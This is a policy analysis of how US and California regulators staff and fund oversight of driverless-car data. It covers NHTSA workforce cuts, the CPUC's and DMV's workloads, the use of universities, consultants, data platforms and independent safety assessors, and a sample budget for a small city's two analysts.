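NHTSA had little spare capacity even before it lost staff. A 2023 audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that NHTSA's defects office had modernized its data systems but missed its timeliness goals for all five types of investigation examined. Investigators stored information in several separate systems because contractor problems, staffing problems and a budget shortfall had kept the agency from combining them, according to Automotive Report's *Audit finds National Highway Traffic Safety Administration auto safety defect probes*. Investigations usually take four to 18 months (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

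An earlier review by GAO, Congress's audit office, examined whether the transport department had the workforce to oversee automation. Nearly a third of NHTSA's engineers would be eligible to retire within five years, according to FreightWaves' *DOT may not be ready to take on automation safety*. The department had also surveyed the skills of only the cybersecurity staff who protected its own networks, so it couldn't tell whether it had the skills to oversee vehicles.

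NHTSA laid off 4% of its staff in February 2025 (Laing, 2025, *U.S. auto safety agency that’s probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff*). Many more people then took financial incentives to leave. The agency's workforce fell 30%, from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Burnett's *NHTSA to shed over 25% of workforce under new Trump rules* reports a similar drop, from 772 to 555.

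The cuts hit the Office of Automation Safety especially hard. Senator Maria Cantwell said at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that the office had at one point been down to four people. Jalopnik's *Autonomous Vehicles Are Tangled Up In Red Tape* reports that the departures slowed exemptions from federal vehicle standards, which some driverless-car companies need. The cuts therefore hurt the industry as well as its critics.

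NHTSA disputed a congressman's claim that it had lost as much as 35% of its expert staff, and said in June 2025 that it was strengthening its automation office, according to Carrier Management (2025). NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* suggests some hiring across the agency, since it lists 603 full-time positions for 2026, about 50 more than the agency's headcount in January. But it gives no separate figure for the automation office, so outsiders can't tell how far that office has recovered.

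The budget then shows a further fall to 544 positions in 2027, but only because 59 posts would move to a fund that serves the entire transport department, as part of a plan to centralize information technology, procurement and human resources. Centralizing could make the department's computing more efficient, but it could also leave NHTSA's analysts waiting for another office to fix their database. The request contains no new money to replace the $150 million a year that a 2021 infrastructure law provided for crash data.

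NHTSA should still be able to screen crash reports after these cuts. It estimates that screening costs $707,828 a year, or about $74 a report, and the work needs only about three full-time analysts. The shortage is more likely to affect the next step, in which engineers investigate suspicious reports to find out why the car crashed. It could also delay NHTSA's plan to turn the crash-reporting order into a permanent regulation. Legis1 reports that between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered the agency to write 22 rules, and that by 2022 the agency had finished six, all late.

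### California's workload

Neither the California DMV nor the CPUC appears to publish a headcount for its work on autonomous-vehicle data, so their capacity is harder to measure. Both have made choices that suggest staff time is short. The DMV decided its staff would not have to review an explanation of every hard-braking event. At the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Commissioner Matthew Baker said he wanted data requirements that wouldn't unduly burden the companies or the commission's staff.

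The clearest evidence comes from another programme, the Clean Miles Standard for ride-hailing emissions. The California Public Utilities Commission had given its staff until 31 December 2026 to publish two reports, one on how the standard affects drivers with low and moderate incomes, and one on progress and unexpected barriers. Its *Decision Addressing Modifications to Decision 24-03-001* (2026) cited "workload concerns" and required staff only to begin both reports in 2026.

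Uber and Lyft argued that the commission should not enforce the emissions targets until it had published the report on barriers. The commission postponed that decision. The dispute shows that unfinished analysis can give companies grounds to challenge enforcement. The delay also makes the robotaxi companies' doubts about monthly reporting look more reasonable, although it doesn't prove that staff in another programme would fall behind.

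The same decision saves time by letting small ride-hailing companies claim an exemption through a simpler filing. This is now possible because staff can confirm the companies' mileage from data they already collect.

### Ways to build capacity

Contractors can do some of this work, but an agency still needs enough expertise to tell whether they have done it well. It can pay for that expertise by charging the companies it regulates. Passenger carriers in California already pay the CPUC a small percentage of their revenue. If Waymo's rides in the state cost $20 on average, its revenue at September 2026's volume would be about $367 million a year. A 0.3% fee would then raise $1.1 million, enough to pay for five analysts at NHTSA's estimated cost of $107.54 an hour.

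This approach is weak because one company would provide almost all the money. If the state suspended Waymo, the state would lose the income that pays for investigating the company. A reserve fund, or a guaranteed minimum from the general budget, would remove that incentive to be lenient.

Funding doesn't help much if an agency can't offer competitive salaries or takes a year to hire someone. NHTSA's cost estimate assumes an analyst earning $66.14 an hour, or about $138,000 a year, which is far less than many engineers earn at companies like Waymo. The US Department of Homeland Security had the same problem hiring cybersecurity experts, so in 2021 it launched a separate hiring system that tests applicants' skills directly and lets the department pay them more than ordinary civil-service grades allow. A transport agency could do the same for a few specialists in driving software.

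Secondments bring in expertise faster, but usually for a short time. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, states and non-profits. NHTSA brought in Missy Cummings, then an engineering professor at Duke University, as a senior safety adviser in 2021. Elon Musk accused her of bias against Tesla. An expert borrowed from a robotaxi company would raise concerns about bias towards that company, so agencies need to settle conflicts of interest before the person starts.

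Training existing staff costs less, and they already know the agency's rules and records. The US transport department has long trained state and local officials in transport technology. An analyst can learn to check and match files within months, but training is unlikely to teach them to find a fault in driving software.

Agencies can also share a specialist unit. Britain's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, set up in 2015, combined staff from the transport and business departments. The US transport department created the Highly Automated Systems Safety Center of Excellence to give its road, rail and air agencies a common pool of experts. But a shared unit can be easy to cut because no agency depends on it completely. The White House (2026) budget appears to list no spending on the centre for 2027.

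A shared database is a more modest option. According to the Congressional Research Service, states can send the data they collect about automated vehicles to NHTSA through its voluntary AV TEST programme, and NHTSA puts it in a national database. This works only if states collect similar data and choose to send it.

California has an especially good case for sharing staff, because the DMV and the CPUC receive different files about the same cars. One joint team could check both sets, compare the mileage and match the stoppage records, while each agency kept its own power over permits. Companies would also have one place to send corrections.

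### Data that nobody can use yet

The companies' objection to monthly reports reflects a broader argument that agencies shouldn't demand data they can't use. Collecting unused data costs money and creates a privacy risk. It can also give the public false confidence, since people may assume someone reads the reports. The agency will share the blame if a car kills someone and the warning signs were in a report nobody had read.

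An agency can hire analysts later, but it can't go back and record events it missed. In 2023 San Francisco asked the California Public Utilities Commission to make companies report all their past unplanned stops in driverless service. The commission instead began collecting these reports in January 2025, so California has no consistent public count from the period when Cruise's fleet was causing many of the city's complaints. Researchers studying whether robotaxis have become less disruptive since then have to rely on partial records.

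Recording data early is easier to justify than sending all of it to the agency. Regulators can require companies to keep detailed logs in a standard format for several years, and to report only the events and totals that staff will read. Germany's rules for storing data during remote interventions and near misses work roughly this way. The logs will still exist if the agency later needs them or gains the staff to study them.

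This arrangement depends on companies preserving the logs honestly, so the agency should regularly ask for a small random sample. Even when it is short of staff, it should also routinely collect a few kinds of data, including mileage, crashes and stops that block emergency crews. These data take little work to process, and without them the agency might never learn of a problem that would have given it reason to ask.

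## Which work can be given to outsiders?

An agency that is short of staff can pay a university to study a question, buy traffic data from a company, or require operators to get an outside safety review. Each of these gives an outsider influence over what the agency knows, so the agency has to check who else pays the outsider and make sure it keeps the data and know-how when the contract ends.

### Universities, laboratories and consultants

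The California DMV hired PATH, a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, to help with its first rules on autonomous vehicles. A 2012 law gave the DMV a little over two years to write the rules, and the department had never worked on complex technology. *Answering the Challenges of Regulating Automated Vehicle Testing and Development in California* (Nowakowski and Shladover, 2014) describes how PATH's engineers met developers, held a workshop for almost 200 people and assembled a panel of industry experts to comment on possible rules. The testing rules took effect in September 2014.

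PATH's most useful finding was probably that failures are normal during testing, so safety depends on the test driver and the company's procedures as well as the technology. The DMV could review driver training and procedures without judging the software. For commercial service, PATH compared several ways of certifying safety, including those used for railways and in the European car industry, but found no clear best one, so the DMV still had to choose.

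Universities can also collect information that operators don't have. According to the California State Assembly, a Berkeley survey found that 51% of San Francisco's pedestrians and cyclists trusted autonomous vehicles, compared with 72.5% of people who rode in them.

California's transport department, Caltrans, has its own contract with PATH from January 2024 to 31 December 2026, according to Caltrans' *Future Mobility Research Center (FMRC) Contract* (2024). A Caltrans progress note describes one result, software that turns written crash records and DMV reports into simulated road scenes. Engineers can use these scenes to test how a driving system would handle a similar situation, but any errors in a company's account of a crash will carry over into the simulation.

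When a contract like this ends, the agency can be left with software that nobody on its staff knows how to run. It can reduce this risk by requiring open code and written instructions, and by having one of its own employees work on the project from the start.

University researchers can also have conflicts of interest. California PATH reports that a consortium of private companies funds its affiliate Berkeley DeepDrive, which works on automated driving. This doesn't show that PATH's advice to the state was biased, but an agency should ask research centres to disclose their affiliates' funding as well as their own.

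Expertise is also of limited use without data. Young, Duvall and Lott (2025), in *Automated Ride Hailing*, a presentation from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, warn that their conclusions depend on the accuracy of other people's data. They took Waymo's ride counts from news sites and the average American's yearly mileage from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. They estimated that Waymo gains a human lifetime of driving experience every two weeks, but their own figures of 675,000 miles for a lifetime and a million miles a week for Waymo imply less than five days. An agency needs someone who will catch such mistakes before they reach a decision-maker.

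Outside research can delay a decision, as it did in Washington, D.C. A law required the city's transport department, DDOT, to report by fall 2022 on how to accommodate autonomous vehicles safely, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). DDOT later hired a team led by the engineering firm Kimley-Horn, which did much of its work between July and December 2024. UrbanTurf's *DC Moves Forward on Self-Driving Taxi Study* reports that a funding gap also held up the study.

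*State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the team's first report, came out in April 2026. It mostly covers material published before April 2025 and makes no recommendations. DDOT (2026) promised a second report, on legislation, for that summer. The city council was holding up a bill to allow robotaxis until that report arrived, according to Axios' *D.C. to release major robotaxi study this summer* (2026). The city could have published the interviews and the comparison of state laws as the team finished them, while they were still current.

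Consultants cost more per hour than employees but can be cheaper for a short job. DDOT (2025) paid Kimley-Horn $164.60 an hour for a contract worker on other planning work, about 53% more than NHTSA's estimated cost for an analyst. At those rates, a consultant is cheaper if the work would fill less than about two-thirds of a full-time post. The comparison leaves out the knowledge the agency loses when the consultant leaves.

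### Data platforms and data trusts

A commercial data platform collects feeds from many companies, converts them to one format and displays them on a map. The Populus platform also checks the data for errors, compares the data with a city's rules and calculates the fees operators owe. Santa Monica chose it for its shared mobility programme, and Populus claims more than 100 cities as customers. But a platform can process only the data a city is entitled to receive. Most US cities can't require a feed from robotaxi companies, so a platform they buy won't show them where the cars get stuck.

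Cities can still buy general traffic data, which could help them measure whether streets slow down after a robotaxi service arrives. C/CAG, the association of local governments in San Mateo County, chose StreetLight Data, which estimates travel patterns from location data, through a competitive process. The subscription cost $275,000 in the first year, $363,000 in each of the next two (C/CAG, 2022), and $363,000 in the fourth (C/CAG, 2024). If the county government and its 20 cities split the $363,000 equally, each would pay about $17,000 per year.

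Darien, a small city in Illinois, planned to pay $24,750 a year for a traffic-data service called Urban SDK. City staff recommended buying it without competing bids because they believed no other supplier offered its features. Skipping bids saves time, but the city may have little choice if the supplier raises its price. The contract should let the city regularly download its data in a common format and keep the data after it stops using the service. It should also require the supplier to explain changes in its methods, because a new way of estimating speeds could be mistaken for a change in traffic.

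Cities can also buy through a purchasing cooperative, which negotiates a contract that many public bodies can use. The cooperative Sourcewell awarded one to Populus for managing kerbs and parking, according to the International Parking & Mobility Institute's *Populus Awarded Parking and Curbside Management Contract through Sourcewell*. Populus has since joined IPS Group. A city's contract should therefore state whether a vendor's new owner may use the data, and for what.

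A platform that also sells services to operators has a reason not to upset them. The city should ask the platform which operators are its customers, and have city staff check a sample of the platform's results against the raw records.

Sometimes the operator and the platform have the same owner. In a pilot programme, Waymo shares data on the potholes its cars detect with cities through Waze, a navigation app owned by its sister company Google. The data is useful for road repairs, but Waymo decides what to share and where. CBS News reports that the pilot left out the Dallas area, although Waymo operates there. Cities should accept this data but still require reports on stalled cars.

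A data trust would put an independent body in charge of the data, with rules about who could use them and for what. The International Transport Forum listed data trusts among tools that were just emerging. Sidewalk Labs, then a sister company of Waymo, proposed one for a waterfront district in Toronto but abandoned the whole project in 2020. There is little evidence yet that a trust would work for robotaxi data.

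A trust could help several cities share one secure database and reassure companies that rivals won't see their records. But it could also put the data outside public-records law or refuse a regulator's request. Any agreement should therefore guarantee regulators direct access for investigations and require the trust to return the data to the public agencies if it closes.

### Safety assessors

NHTSA developed a detailed plan for independent safety assessment and then dropped it. In January 2025, it proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would report more about their driverless vehicles and could receive exemptions from federal vehicle standards (NHTSA, 2025). Every application would have needed an outside assessor's review.

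The assessor would have checked whether the company followed relevant industry standards and whether the evidence supported its safety case. It would also have estimated how quickly the company would respond to a stalled vehicle, and could have examined how many vehicles each remote worker looked after. Waymo declined to give San Francisco that last figure after the December 2025 blackout.

To prevent conflicts of interest, the proposal disqualified any assessor that was owned or controlled by an interested company, had a financial stake in one, or earned a fee that depended on the result. An assessor that had helped develop the vehicle could still take part, but the applicant had to disclose the connection.

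Applicants also had to list any other assessments they had started. Otherwise a company could end an unfavourable review early and hire someone more sympathetic. The assessor had to report any documents that the company refused to show, and NHTSA could speak to the assessor freely. A good review would not guarantee admission to the programme.

The main weakness was that the company would still have chosen the assessor. Even with a fixed fee, an assessor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. It would be safer for the regulator to choose from a list of qualified assessors, charge the company and pay the assessor directly. Changing assessors every few years would help too, although each new one would need time to learn the system.

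NHTSA withdrew the AV STEP proposal in June 2026, so the programme never produced an assessment. The agency said it expected few companies to join, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Industry groups thought the reporting burden outweighed the benefits, and some commenters objected to the assessor requirement. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, wanted to make the programme mandatory. The Council had a point, because a company with a weak safety case could have stayed out of a voluntary programme.

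In Europe, an approval authority can appoint an outside organization, called a technical service, to test and inspect vehicles, but the authority still decides whether to approve them. The manufacturer usually pays for the work and can choose which country's authority to approach, so it may look for a lenient one.

Paying a public authority directly doesn't remove the pressure on reviewers. Tesla, for example, complained to the Dutch vehicle authority about its bill and its review. Europe could adopt NHTSA's idea of making applicants disclose earlier assessments. It could also publish a summary of each review so that other countries can judge how thorough it was.

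### Expert panels

Panels work well when an agency has capable staff who lack one kind of knowledge. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, had a small team design a permit system for driverless cars, with advice from Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, two academics who work on automated-vehicle safety. A company would start with few cars and tight limits on where and when they could drive, then progress through five stages by meeting targets for crashes, long stops and blocked emergency crews.

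The team had to test the system on an invented company because the real data were inadequate. The invented fleet drove 220 million miles without a driver and grew to about 3,000 cars. Even in its worst months, it had about 400 stops of more than two minutes. Three months after the authority published the framework, Waymo's fleet had about four times as many such stops in eleven hours of the San Francisco blackout. The invented data evidently included nothing like the blackout, so the team could not test how the permit system would handle a failure that affects many cars at once.

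Panels can also give advice that changes little. NHTSA paid the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to develop a model policy for states, partly to avoid a patchwork of different rules. The association's working group had 20 members, according to Soriano's *Autonomous Vehicles in California* (2019). Years later, Buckley and colleagues described the patchwork as a persistent problem. In Texas, university staff working for a task force wrote *Automated Vehicle Safety Validation, Data, and Metrics* (Chin, Gold and Moore, 2021), but the state's 2025 law still did not require routine reports on mileage or stalled cars.

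The pool of experts is small. Steven Shladover helped PATH advise the California DMV, spoke at the CPUC's workshop on data, and later worked on the Washington study. His experience is valuable, but agencies that consult the same few people may all miss the same problem. Agencies should publish the advice they receive and ask at least one person outside that group to criticize it.

### Analysts who work from public filings

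Some of the most useful outside work costs agencies nothing. Independent analysts found the rise in Waymo's empty miles in the CPUC's quarterly files, and the insurance institute used NHTSA's crash reports to study Waymo's safety. Neither needed a contract with the regulator, so they could choose questions the regulator had not considered.

Platform Aeronaut had imported 23.8 million rows from 156 of the CPUC's data files by September 2026. This makes the filings much easier to search, but it can't restore what companies have redacted. The tracker could find full identification numbers for only 87 Waymo vehicles in California, although 829 had driven in the part of San Francisco affected by the blackout. Texas collects less data than California, but it publishes a list of currently registered vehicles, which California doesn't, so outsiders can learn more about registered vehicles in Texas.

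Access can also get worse over time. Waymo stopped publicly disclosing its number of trips in San Francisco in 2025, according to SFCTA. The service was growing quickly at the time. The CPUC's website listed some confidentiality claims as "under review" for more than three years.

Independent analysts may make mistakes, stop updating their work or have clients they don't mention. An agency that uses their figures should save a copy of the original files and repeat the important calculations. It can also help them by publishing corrections in one place and keeping old versions of files online.

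### Decisions that an agency can't hand over

Outsiders can suggest questions, but the agency has to decide which ones matter because it knows what decisions it faces. A city choosing where to allow pickups, for example, won't get much help from a general review of autonomous-vehicle policy. A consultant may also prefer questions it can answer with data it already has.

How much risk to accept is also a political decision. In an example from SFCTA, which called its own performance standards placeholders, a hypothetical company blocked first responders 39 times over 220 million miles and still kept its permit for the final stage. At that rate, a fleet driving as far as Waymo did in California in the second quarter of 2026 would block them about five times a quarter. An expert can do that calculation and estimate the harm, but people who answer to the public should decide whether five is too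 many.

Enforcement also has to stay with a public body. A contractor can find that a company left 40 stops out of its report, but only an official with legal authority can restrict the company's permit. The company must be able to challenge that decision, so the agency needs to understand the contractor's evidence well enough to defend it at a hearing.

### A city with two analysts

Suppose a robotaxi company starts a service with 150 cars in a Californian city of 300,000 people. The city has two analysts, who together work about 3,600 hours a year. The city can't suspend the service, but it can change kerb rules, object to the CPUC about an expansion and ask the DMV to restrict the cars.

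The analysts should start with a log of every 911 call, fire report and bus delay that involves a robotaxi. The city already owns these records, and the company doesn't control them. If each car had one long stop a month, there would be 1,800 stops a year. Spending ten minutes on each would take 300 hours, which two people could manage.

The city then needs the state's records to check for anything missing from its log. It should ask the CPUC for records of each long stop and of the miles driven in the city, and the DMV for immobilization reports. SFCTA has published templates for mileage and unplanned stops that the city could copy.

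One way to divide the work is shown below. The prices for traffic data and engineering advice are close to what Darien and Washington paid. The hours and the cost of the university study are assumptions.

| Work | Who does it | Yearly time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the log and matching it with state records | City analysts | 1,100 hours |
| Watching pickups and measuring bus delays | City analysts | 600 hours |
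| Advising the council and taking part in state proceedings | City analysts | 900 hours |
| Writing contracts and checking outsiders' work | City analysts | 500 hours |
| Responding to unexpected events | City analysts | 500 hours |
| Traffic speeds and volumes | Commercial platform | $25,000 |
| Rider survey and comparison with similar districts | University | $80,000 |
| 200 hours of specialist engineering advice | Consultant | $33,000 |
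| Mileage, long stops and immobilizations | CPUC and DMV | No fee assumed, but a confidentiality agreement |
| Review of the company's safety case | DMV | Nothing from the city |

The city would spend $138,000 on outside work. If the council offered only $50,000, the analysts should still pay for the traffic data and about 150 hours of engineering advice, and postpone the university study. Researchers can survey riders later, when there are more of them, but the city needs to record traffic before the service grows.

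The city shouldn't pay for its own review of the safety case. It has no right to see the full document and no power to reject it, so the money would be better spent on evidence the DMV can use. If the log showed robotaxis blocking the same fire station three times in a month, the analysts could send the DMV the times, locations and dispatch records, and ask it to keep the cars off that street.

The state might refuse to share its records or take a year to answer. The analysts would then have only the log and the public filings. They could report the number of times robotaxis had blocked a bus or fire engine, but not the rate per mile. In that case, the council should make access to local mileage its first request when the company next asks the CPUC for permission to expand.
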